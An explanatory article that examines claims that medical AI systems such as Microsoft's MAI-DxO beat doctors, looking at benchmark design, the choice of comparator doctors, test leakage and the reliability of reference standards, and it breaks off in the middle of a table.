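# Testing claims that AI outperforms doctors when the product is already in public use

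## What is claimed when an AI is said to beat doctors?

In medicine, a superhuman claim is a claim that an AI system performs a stated task, such as diagnosis, better than qualified doctors. Microsoft made one on 22 October 2026. Its researchers reported in *Science* that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft AI published its own announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the same day. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence", as Сизов reported on a Ukrainian news site in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026).

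OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT, its general chatbot, about health. OpenAI and Microsoft had also each opened a dedicated health assistant to people in the United States. Both assistants are direct-to-consumer products, meaning that a company offers them to the public with no professional between the product and the user.

Readers may conclude from these two facts that the assistant on their phone diagnoses better than their doctor. Neither company claimed this when it launched its assistant. Microsoft tested a research system on prepared cases, and both companies tell users that the assistants do not replace a doctor. But Microsoft has linked the research to the product. Suleyman described the consumer assistant as the "first steps towards a medical superintelligence" in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health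 AI tool* (2026), seven months before the *Science* paper.

### The assistants and their stated purposes

Patients were bypassing doctors long before chatbots existed. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* cites a 2025 editorial in which the physician Joel Selanikio traced the habit back to over-the-counter drugs and online search engines. The assistants of 2026 add access to the user's medical record.

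OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, at first for a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect Apple Health, apps such as MyFitnessPal and, in the United States, their medical records. ChatGPT used this material to explain recent test results, help prepare for appointments, advise on diet and exercise, or compare insurance options based on the person's past care. Health information from that space did not flow into the user's other chats. OpenAI wrote that the product would support medical care without replacing it, and that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

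In July OpenAI removed much of the separation between ChatGPT's health space and its other conversations. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, by default after asking permission. For example, it can compare a new lab result with earlier ones or consider a dietary restriction when someone asks for a restaurant. The rollout covers adults in the United States on free and paid plans. OpenAI again described the product as "supporting, not replacing" professional care and advised users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. It also advertised its models' progress in triage, specifically in recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI had disclaimed diagnosis in January, but by July it was promoting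 a skill that patients rely on in much the same way.

In January, OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions, and in July it put the figure at over 300 million. These figures are easy to mistake for the number of people using ChatGPT Health, but they cover anyone who asks ChatGPT about health. The January figure cannot be a count of ChatGPT Health users, because OpenAI published it on the day the product opened to its first few. OpenAI did not say in either announcement how many people use the Health feature or have connected a record to it.

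Microsoft opened a waiting list for its own assistant, Copilot Health, on 12 March 2026. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Copilot Health*, reported that Microsoft's consumer products together answer more than 50 million health questions a day. Because one person can ask many questions, comparing this figure with OpenAI's weekly count of people can't show which company has the larger audience. The figure also covers far more than Copilot Health, which Microsoft has since opened as a preview to US adults with a Microsoft 365 consumer subscription.

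Copilot Health can read data from more than 50 kinds of wearable device, records from more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers, and laboratory results from the testing company Function. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, the company stores a user's conversations, for 18 months by default, and a short profile of the user's age, sex, health history and goals. It does not store the connected records or wearable data, which the assistant reads during a conversation or when generating suggestions for the user's home page.

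On that help page, Microsoft calls Copilot Health a "direct-to-consumer wellness product" and says it is not for diagnosing or treating medical conditions. Microsoft also invites users to ask "what your symptoms might mean" and what kind of care to look for. Explaining what symptoms might mean differs from making a diagnosis mainly in how firmly the answer is stated, and a person with chest pain may not notice the difference.

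A product's intended use is the purpose its maker gives it, and this largely decides whether medical device law applies. Actual use can go well beyond that purpose. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told the trade outlet Healthcare Brew that people will realistically use these assistants in ways their makers do not intend. Testers therefore have to choose between testing what the maker says the product is for and what people do with it. They will face the same choice with other companies' products. Amazon has a consumer chatbot called Health AI, and The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare among the health launches of January 2026.

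### Five parts of a claim

Nobody can check the statement "this AI is better than doctors" as it stands, because it doesn't specify the task, the patients, what the AI is compared with, the measure or the conditions of use. Press coverage of Microsoft's October claim supplies all five. Reuters describes the task and the cases, Сизов describes the doctors, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the measure and the setting.

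| Part | What a reader needs to know | Microsoft's claim of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What does the AI do? | It works towards a diagnosis in steps, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order |
| Patients | Whose cases are they? | More than 300 unusual and confusing cases, and a separate set from emergency departments |
| Comparator | Better than whom, or than what? | Primary care doctors and general internists, each working alone |
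| Measure | Better by what yardstick? | Agreement with the expected diagnosis; estimated cost of the tests |
| Conditions of use | Who uses it, where, and with what information? | A simulation |

Retellings tend to leave out which doctors the AI was compared with. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which presented an earlier round of results, compared MAI-DxO with "a group of experienced physicians". Reuters referred to general physicians in 2026. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader of the first could easily picture the specialists or hospital teams who usually handle cases this hard. Сизов points out that neither was part of the October comparison.

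A user at home who cannot get a doctor's appointment for three weeks is choosing between the assistant, a web search and no care, so a doctor may not be the relevant comparator. The assistant could leave that person better off even if it is clearly worse than a doctor. An assistant that is better than the average doctor could still do harm if it persuaded people to skip an examination that no chatbot can carry out.

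Process measures assess what someone did, such as whether the diagnosis in the record was appropriate, while outcome measures record what happened to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Microsoft's simulation used process measures and, as EconoTimes notes, did not establish patient outcomes. Results on the two can differ because a correct diagnosis changes little if every likely cause has the same treatment, and a wrong one often does no harm when the illness passes by itself.

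An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the choice of patients alone. Suppose an AI system recognises a rare disease in 90 of every 100 people who have it, while general doctors recognise it in 40. The system also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5 of every 100 people who do not have it, while the doctors do so in 1. On a test made up entirely of people with the disease, the system would win by 90 to 40, and it would be true to say that it diagnoses better than doctors.

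Suppose the system and the doctors then work in ordinary practices, where one patient in 1,000 has the disease. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have it, and the system finds 90 of them while the doctors find 40. Of the 99,900 who do not have it, the system wrongly diagnoses 4,995 and the doctors 999. Over all patients, the doctors are right 98.9% of the time and the system 95.0%. The claim "It diagnoses better than doctors" is now false by the same measure as before, overall accuracy, although neither the system nor the doctors have changed. Whether finding 50 more cases is worth almost 4,000 more false alarms depends on how dangerous the disease is and what the follow-up tests involve. People can reasonably disagree about that, and calling either one "better" obscures the disagreement.

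People can use the same sentence to make other claims. The system might beat general doctors but lose to specialists in the disease. It might do well when a clinician types in an orderly history but badly when a frightened person leaves out the symptom that matters. It might name the right disease more often than any doctor without helping any patient live longer. The original claim, about the test with only diseased patients, could be true even if all these others were false, so evidence for it would not be evidence for them.

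Nearly all the parts of Microsoft's October claim are different for Copilot Health. Its users are subscribers who type their own questions at home, and many would otherwise have searched the web. The stated task is also different, since Microsoft says Copilot Health does not diagnose. Gross and colleagues promised that features drawing on the diagnostic research would enter the product only after "rigorous clinical evaluations" and with clear labels. They explained medical superintelligence as AI that would combine a general physician's breadth of knowledge with a specialist's depth. That explanation covers what a system would know, but not whose health would improve, by what measure, or compared with what.

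### What could count as evidence

Most claims that an AI outperforms doctors rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The cases are often vignettes, which are patient descriptions written for a test. Scoring requires a reference standard, the answer counted as correct, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. OpenAI evaluates its health models on HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians wrote the scoring rules, so a high score means that an answer contains what those physicians think a good answer should contain. Benchmarks are quick enough to run that a company can repeat one on every new model before release.

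In medicine, the correct answer often becomes known late or never. A doctor or a chatbot may tell someone that a mole is harmless, and the mistake may become clear only when cancer is found two years later. If a stomach pain goes away after a week, probably nobody will ever learn what caused it. Test makers can use only cases with a firm answer, but those cases look little like everyday practice. Otherwise they can ask experts for the answer, but this makes it hard to test a claim that the AI is more accurate than experts.

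A randomised trial tests whether patients do better with the AI. Researchers randomly assign people or clinicians to a group that uses the AI or to one that gets usual care or another comparator. Random assignment balances the other differences between the groups on average. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI, even if they never learn each person's correct diagnosis.

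But whether someone recovers also depends on how ill they were, what treatment they could get, whether they followed the advice, and luck. Most minor complaints clear up whatever anyone recommends, so a good adviser and a mediocre one can have nearly identical results across a few hundred people. A trial that small would have little statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists), so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

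Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of data on a product's safety and performance once it is on sale. It can cover far more people than any trial, under the conditions in which they actually use the product. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes this sort of learning for Copilot Health, with a phased rollout that will let the company "learn from real users" while it maintains its safety evaluations. Because tens of millions of health questions arrive each day, the idea of using public use itself as the test is clearly appealing.

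Nobody follows up with most of these users. A patient who gets worse may return to the same clinic, or the next hospital may write to the doctor who first saw them. When someone asks a chatbot about a headache, the company may never learn whether it was a migraine or a bleed. Copilot Health has a thumbs-down button for answers that seem wrong or unsafe, but someone the assistant has wrongly reassured has no reason to press it. Connected medical records could in principle reveal a later admission or a changed diagnosis, but only for users who had connected their records and stayed connected, and only if somebody checked.

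## How have AI systems done against doctors in tests?

Most published comparisons of AI with doctors use prepared cases, which let a company test its AI without following up any patients. AI systems outperformed doctors in the best-known comparisons of 2025 and 2026, often by a wide margin. How much those results mean depends on where the cases came from, how the testers marked the answers and what resources they let the doctors use.

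### How Microsoft's benchmark works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO on the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). Microsoft's researchers made the benchmark from 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from clinicopathological conferences, teaching sessions in which an expert reasons through the record of a puzzling case before hearing the confirmed diagnosis. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

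Earlier researchers gave the AI all the information from these conference cases at once and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. Microsoft's version also tests the decisions that come before a diagnosis, such as what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. The doctor or AI taking the test starts with two or three sentences about the patient, who in one case is a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high share of red cells in the blood. The test-taker can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

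A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers each request. It gives a result only when the test-taker orders a specific test, so it refuses a request for "blood work" but gives the numbers for a complete blood count. It does not interpret results or offer hints.

Many sensible requests were for information that the published case did not include. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but test-takers could infer from this that the request would not lead them to the diagnosis. The researchers then had it make up results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

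OpenAI's o3 model marks the final answer on a five-point scale, using criteria that physicians wrote. A four or five counts as correct. A four means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, and treatment would stay largely the same.

In the 2025 study, o3 also powered the main versions of MAI-DxO, so the same model produced answers and marked them. To check the marking, Microsoft's physicians marked 112 answers themselves, half from the AI and half from doctors. They disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought o3's marking was too strict. This is reassuring about the marking, but the check didn't test whether the journal's diagnoses were right.

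The benchmark also adds up the cost of each case. It charges $300 for a run of questions, which it treats as one visit to a doctor, and prices each test at what a large American health system listed for it in 2023. This discourages test-takers from ordering every test. The total is an estimate, and no hospital has realized any savings calculated from it.

### What MAI-DxO adds to a language model

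MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that organises how a language model works through a task. It has one model play five doctors with different jobs. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After these roles debate in writing, the system asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

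Nori and colleagues describe a case in which this helped. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With a simple prompt, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In MAI-DxO, the role that tracks hypotheses raised the possibility of a toxin inside the hospital in the first round. When questioned about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

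Measuring how much the orchestration contributes on average requires testing the same model with and without it, because one good example can't show this. The o3 figures below come from Nori and colleagues, and the others come from the *Science* study, as reported by Сизов.

| Underlying model | Cases | Correct with a simple prompt | Correct with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Complex | 78.6% | 81.9% |
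| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Complex | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | Complex | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Complex | 72% | Almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | About 85% | About 85% |

Most of the lead over doctors comes from the underlying model. In the *Science* study, doctors with reference materials got 36% of the complex cases right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt scored 43 percentage points higher, and Microsoft's orchestration added about four more. On the emergency cases, the orchestration made little difference to the accuracy of either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

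GPT-5.5's 15-point gain from MAI-DxO is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on the complex cases with the simple prompt, so most of the gain could be recovery from a poor start. A better prompt might have produced some of the same gain. The comparison shows what the orchestration adds to a model given minimal instructions, but a hospital or company would give it more.

The orchestration has a clearer effect on the cost of medical tests, cutting the estimated bill for GPT-5 by about $3,000 a case, from roughly $8,400. The benchmark counts the price of the tests, although Сизов describes these sums as the cost of running the AI. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case.

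### The doctors' scores in 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases through a text chat with the same Gatekeeper, and Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They got 19.9% right, and the best doctor got 41%. MAI-DxO with o3 scored between about 80% and 85.5% across all 304 cases, depending on how much it could spend on tests.

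Doctors look things up at work, but Microsoft barred them from doing so in the test because a doctor with a search engine could have found the published case and copied the answer. The headline figure of "four times" the doctors' accuracy depended on that ban.

The *Science* paper partly addressed this by including doctors who could use textbooks and online references. They scored 36% on the complex cases, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for MAI-DxO, as EconoTimes reported. Access to references reduced the AI's lead from nearly four times the doctors' accuracy to 2.3 times. A version of MAI-DxO tuned to save money scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

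The gap narrowed further on the new set of emergency department cases, which are closer to what general doctors see. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them, compared with 47% for the physicians. The AI did about as well as on the complex cases while the doctors did much better, so the size of its lead depends a good deal on how hard the cases are for doctors. The 33-point lead is still large, and it is more relevant to claims about ordinary medicine than the 83%, which has had more publicity.

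### Real charts and patient actors

Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used the records of real emergency patients. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The title of their 2024 preprint began with "Superhuman", which the journal version dropped.

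Researchers tested OpenAI's o1 model on several kinds of task, including 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s conference cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The emergency part of the study used the charts of 76 patients, M3 Global Research reported. The researchers graded diagnoses at three points between each patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

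At the early stage, when the chart contains the least information, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases. The two physicians did so in about 50% and 55%, consistent with the range given in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). This means o1 succeeded with roughly nine more of the 76 patients than the better doctor and 13 more than the other. Chance alone could move each percentage by about 11 points in either direction, so the study is much better evidence that o1 can keep up with emergency physicians when diagnosing from charts than of how far ahead it might be. Results from two doctors also provide little evidence about doctors in general.

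The charts were real, but someone had already examined the patients and written down what mattered. The two physicians and o1 read only the charts, so they couldn't see whether a patient was sweating, limping or struggling to breathe, signs that doctors in an emergency department use all the time.

Google built its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to hold the consultation itself. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the physicians'.

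*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025) extended the testing of AMIE to treatment over several visits, comparing it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Specialists judged that AMIE's overall plans were at least as good as the doctors' and that it specified treatments more precisely.

An actor is a better stand-in for a patient than the Gatekeeper, because an actor can be worried or vague and has to understand the question. But actors work from a script that contains the answer, and they are less likely than a member of the public to forget the one fact the scenario depends on.

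*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in 2026, comes closer to the work of a hospital ward. It tests an agent called MIRA on cases from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymised hospital records. The records include the patient's main diagnosis, the tests that the hospital's doctors requested in the first 24 hours, the procedures they carried out and the drugs they gave, so the researchers can compare whole courses of action. Two groups of doctors, one of four and one of six, worked on the cases under the same conditions as MIRA.

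The design's weakness is that the records show what the hospital did, not necessarily what it should have done. An agent would depart from the record by leaving out either a pointless scan or a vital one.

The MIMIC-IV records come from Beth Israel Deaconess, the same hospital whose emergency patients Brodeur and colleagues studied. Microsoft plans its first hospital study of MAI-DxO there too. Results from one American teaching hospital may hold elsewhere, but two studies that draw on it confirm each other less strongly than two studies from different health systems would.

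### Scoring advice instead of diagnoses

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health want to know whether to worry and what to do, and don't need a rare disease identified. Their questions may have many acceptable answers. OpenAI tries to score such answers with HealthBench.

For *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A language model decides which criteria the AI's last reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

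Suppose someone reports chest pain, and the list gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about blood thinners and 5 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for assuring them that the cause is harmless. A reply in plain language that recommends an ambulance but adds that the pain is surely just indigestion would get 10 plus 5 minus 8, or 7 of 20 points (35%). A reply that asks about blood thinners in plain language but never mentions an ambulance would get 50%, even though it is plainly more dangerous. Physicians can choose weights that make this less likely, but any score that adds up merits and faults will sometimes let small merits make up for a serious fault.

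When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, the best model at the time scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% in August. Models were improving quickly on this benchmark, but a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the replies were safe, and it does not show whether a doctor would have done better.

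OpenAI asked physicians to write their own replies. When shown replies from its September 2024 models, the physicians could improve on them, but they could not improve on replies from its April 2025 models. This is some evidence that the models had caught up with physicians at writing replies that score well on HealthBench. Doctors rarely write long messages that cover every point on a list, so they may have lost points for brevity that a patient would have welcomed.

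*First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) presents a benchmark that measures how often AI systems give severely harmful medical recommendations. It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and lists 4,249 possible actions across them, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug. Specialists rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it. An AI's recommendations count as severely harmful if they include a dangerous action or omit a vital one.

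Among the 31 models that Wu and colleagues tested, the worst made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in about 22% of cases. The best models were about 10 percentage points safer than the generalist physicians who answered the same questions. Over three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Someone reading a chatbot's advice would have trouble noticing an omission, because everything the chatbot did say may be correct.

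Models' scores on NOHARM correlated only moderately with their scores on other benchmarks (0.61 to 0.64), so a company can't assume that a model with a high score for knowledge is also among the safest. NOHARM measures the harm that specialists think a model's advice could cause, and no patient received the advice. Its questions came from doctors who had already noticed a problem and described it in medical language.

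### Were the doctors at a disadvantage?

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors in their study were generalists, who might normally refer such cases to specialists. They say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases, and they ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

In the statement that accompanied the *Science* paper, Microsoft later defined medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in both reasoning and coordination, across all stages of care. Beating individual generalists at diagnosis in a simulation, as in Microsoft's test, falls far short of that definition.

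In Microsoft's favour, patients usually see a generalist first, and whether they reach the right specialist depends on what that doctor suspects. In places with few specialists, a generalist may be the only doctor available. The comparison with generalists is therefore relevant to deciding who should assess patients first.

The study of MIRA did include specialists, though not all of them in a relevant field. One of its two groups was four specialists with seven to 11 years of practice at a German university hospital. The other included a doctor who had only just passed the licensing examination, three other trainees, a radiologist and a specialist in blood cancers. The radiologist had 12 years' experience, but radiologists are not experts in planning the first day of treatment for a newly admitted patient.

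A second problem is that the doctors in Microsoft's preprint and the AMIE studies had to work by typing, which suits a language model but is unfamiliar to most physicians. They could not watch a patient's face or press on a painful abdomen. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered the doctors' performance. Some real consultations do happen by telephone or text, and a typed consultation is a fair test of a chatbot that people use by typing, but it poorly represents the care a patient would get from visiting a doctor.

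The doctors' effort may also have affected the results. Microsoft asked its physicians to finish as many cases as they could and didn't tell them whether their answers were right. Each physician worked through about 36 cases, which took some seven hours in total. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, though each case had filled several pages of a medical journal. A doctor whose real patient was getting worse would probably have spent longer.

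Among both doctors and models, those that spent more on tests tended to get better results. But the doctors ordered an average of $2,963 worth of tests and visits per case, while one version of MAI-DxO spent $2,396 and got 79.9% right. The doctors' restraint in ordering tests therefore can't explain the gap, although haste and fatigue may explain some of it.

In a Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 302 of the journal's conference cases to 20 clinicians and asked for ten possible diagnoses for each. The clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis in 34% of cases when they worked unaided, 44% when they could search, and 52% when they had help from Google's model. The model alone reached 59%. Here too, references narrowed the gap but left the AI ahead. Together with the 36% in *Science*, this makes it hard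 to argue that the AI won only because the doctors had no references.

### Tidy cases and patients who need nothing

Writing a test case involves choosing the relevant findings, which is part of diagnosis. Whoever writes a journal case knows the answer and includes the findings that lead to it. SDBench partly corrects for this by hiding the findings until the test-taker asks for them. But its Gatekeeper still replies in clear clinical language, without the errors a patient might make about details such as when the pain began.

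Models are better at the end of a diagnosis than at the beginning, so their results depend on how much information the case provides. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. The models named the final diagnosis very accurately but did worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions a doctor should consider while the cause is still uncertain. This seems to conflict with the finding that o1 did well on early emergency charts, but the two studies used different models and different marking. Brodeur and colleagues also measured o1 against physicians, who do badly too when they have little information, so a model can beat a doctor at an early differential and still be poor at it.

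SDBench has a larger gap, because it contains no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint. A test-taker who assumes that every patient has a serious disease will always be right about that, even when the specific diagnosis is wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, and that they did not know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions. As in the earlier example of a rare disease, false alarms could cancel out the AI's advantage.

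The emergency cases in the *Science* paper are more typical, but most people who go to an emergency department have a stronger reason to seek help than someone typing a question at home. NOHARM penalises harmful actions and so gives some credit for restraint, but its cases also come from patients whose doctors wanted a specialist's opinion. A benchmark for direct-to-consumer products would need many cases in which the right advice is to wait, and it would have to penalise an AI for each unnecessary scan.

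### Leaked test questions

A language model's training text may include the test. A model trained on a published case can reproduce the diagnosis, and its score will then overstate how well it would do with a new patient. The *New England Journal of Medicine* keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have been trained on them anyway.

As a safeguard against memorization, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases were published after the tested models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. Its accuracy should have dropped if it had relied heavily on memorized cases, so this is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain the 2025 result.

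Test cases can no longer be treated as unseen once newer models may have trained on them. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, about a year after the last of the 304 cases, so its training data could include all of them. With a simple prompt it scored 72%, lower than the older GPT-5, which wouldn't be expected if it had memorized the answers. But the score alone can't rule out that it remembered some of them in part.

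Leaked questions were also at issue in a 2026 dispute between OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for clinicians, and Vishwanath and colleagues. Their paper, *Generalist large language models outperform clinical tools on medical benchmarks*, had compared OpenEvidence's tool and another clinical product with three general models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 items from HealthBench and MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. The general models did better.

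Both sets of questions were public before GPT-5 was released, and MedQA had been public for years. Part of a general model's lead could come from earlier exposure to the questions, and a specialised product could have been exposed to them too, so the scores don't establish which system would better answer a clinician's next question. Testers could find out by collecting new cases after the models' training has ended and keeping them private until every system has answered.

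## How can an AI be marked by experts it may surpass?

New, private test cases still need an answer key. If doctors write it, their answers count as correct by definition, even though the test is meant to show whether an AI is better than doctors. An AI loses a mark when it correctly diagnoses a patient whom the doctors misdiagnosed.

### Where the right answer comes from

Reference standards vary widely in rigour, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. Some studies use the diagnosis codes already in patients' charts, and others ask a panel of experts to agree on an answer. The table lists the main sources of a diagnosis from fastest to slowest. Biopsy and autopsy are generally the most trustworthy, the later course of the illness is somewhat less so, and an expert panel is the least trustworthy, but the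 order can change with the disease.

| Source | When it arrives | How far to trust it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | As soon as the experts can read the records | Least | Experts disagree, and they can also agree on a wrong answer |
| Biopsy | Usually within days or weeks | A lot for an established cancer, less for borderline changes | Few people have one unless somebody already suspects disease |
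| Later course of the illness | Weeks to years | A lot if the disease becomes obvious, less if it fades or responds to treatment | Patients drop out of follow-up |
| Autopsy | After death | A lot for which disease was present, less for whether it caused the symptoms | Few patients have one |

A biopsy result also depends partly on the pathologist's judgment. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites a large series of second opinions with a kappa of 0.62 for atypical lobular hyperplasia, an early breast abnormality, and 0.66 for the more advanced lobular carcinoma in situ. In another study it cites, pathologists correctly classified only 17% of the hyperplasias and 58% of the carcinomas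 in situ. Accuracy rose to 74% when the two counted as one condition. The answer key for a test is therefore less reliable when it includes fine distinctions than when it only records whether something is abnormal.

Even an autopsy can mislead. In Alzheimer's disease, pathologists sometimes disagree about what they see in the brain, and their findings do not always match whether the person had dementia, according to *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014).

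### How often experts disagree

Handels and colleagues had three specialists assess 11 patients with suspected dementia. The specialists first worked alone, using records that included two years of follow-up. Averaged over three questions (how severe the impairment was, what caused it and how it had progressed), all three gave the same answer 52% of the time. After they met to discuss their differences, agreement rose to 94%.

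The discussion may have corrected mistakes, or the more persuasive specialists may have won the others over. The specialists' average confidence was 85% both before and after the discussion. When they saw only the first visit, they agreed more often (70%) but were less confident (76%). So neither agreement nor confidence was a good guide to how much the panel knew.

Most studies that rely on an expert panel do not give readers enough information to judge how reliable the panel was. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies published up to 2012. Only 17 gave a figure for how well the experts agreed or how reproducible their verdicts were. Of the 63 studies that stated the panel's size, 47 used two or three people, which is few for diagnoses hard enough to need a panel.

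Recent tests of AI have similar trouble. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of clinicians re-scored 30 cases that expert panels had already marked. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.40 for the main diagnosis and only 0.11 for the list of alternatives (1 would mean identical rankings). In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts marking AI answers did better, agreeing on 69% to 78% of verdicts, depending on what they were judging. They checked the answers against written criteria, which leaves less room for opinion.

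A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. When Cortico Health rechecked the answers for its benchmark *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, the old labels differed from the reference in 37 of 142 cases, or 26%. If the reference was correct, an AI that was right in all 142 cases would have scored 74% against the old labels.

### What a faulty answer key does to the scores

Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer, such as cancer or no cancer. Let *a* be the AI's true accuracy and *r* the accuracy of the reference standard. The AI gets a mark whenever it agrees with the standard. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability *ar* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer, so the AI gets a mark in both situations:

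apparent accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

With a standard that is right 90% of the time, the scores are as follows.

| | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| AI | 0.98 | 0.884 |
| Perfect AI | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The perfect AI seems to get one case in ten wrong. The AI's true lead of 8 points over the doctor also shrinks to 6.4. Rearranging the formula to (1 − *r*) + *a*(2*r* − 1) shows that the standard multiplies every true difference by 2*r* − 1, which is 0.8 here. With a standard that is right only 75% of the time, the 8-point lead would look like 4 points, and researchers would need many more cases to distinguish it from chance. But as long as errors are independent, the better system still comes out ahead on average.

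When there are many possible diagnoses, two wrong answers rarely coincide, so apparent accuracy is close to true accuracy multiplied by the accuracy of the recorded diagnoses. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) gives a diagnostic accuracy of 87.8% for MIRA, the agent that researchers tested on hospital records, and 78.1% for the doctors. If the recorded diagnoses were 90% right and all errors were independent, the true figures would be about 98% and 87%.

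A system's errors are often not independent of the panel's, and a less accurate system can then score higher when marked against the panel's answers. For example, a panel might get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. System A is right in 980 and makes its mistakes independently of the panel. System B is right in 920, but 60 of its 80 mistakes are on cases the panel also gets wrong.

| | System A | System B |
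|---|---|---|
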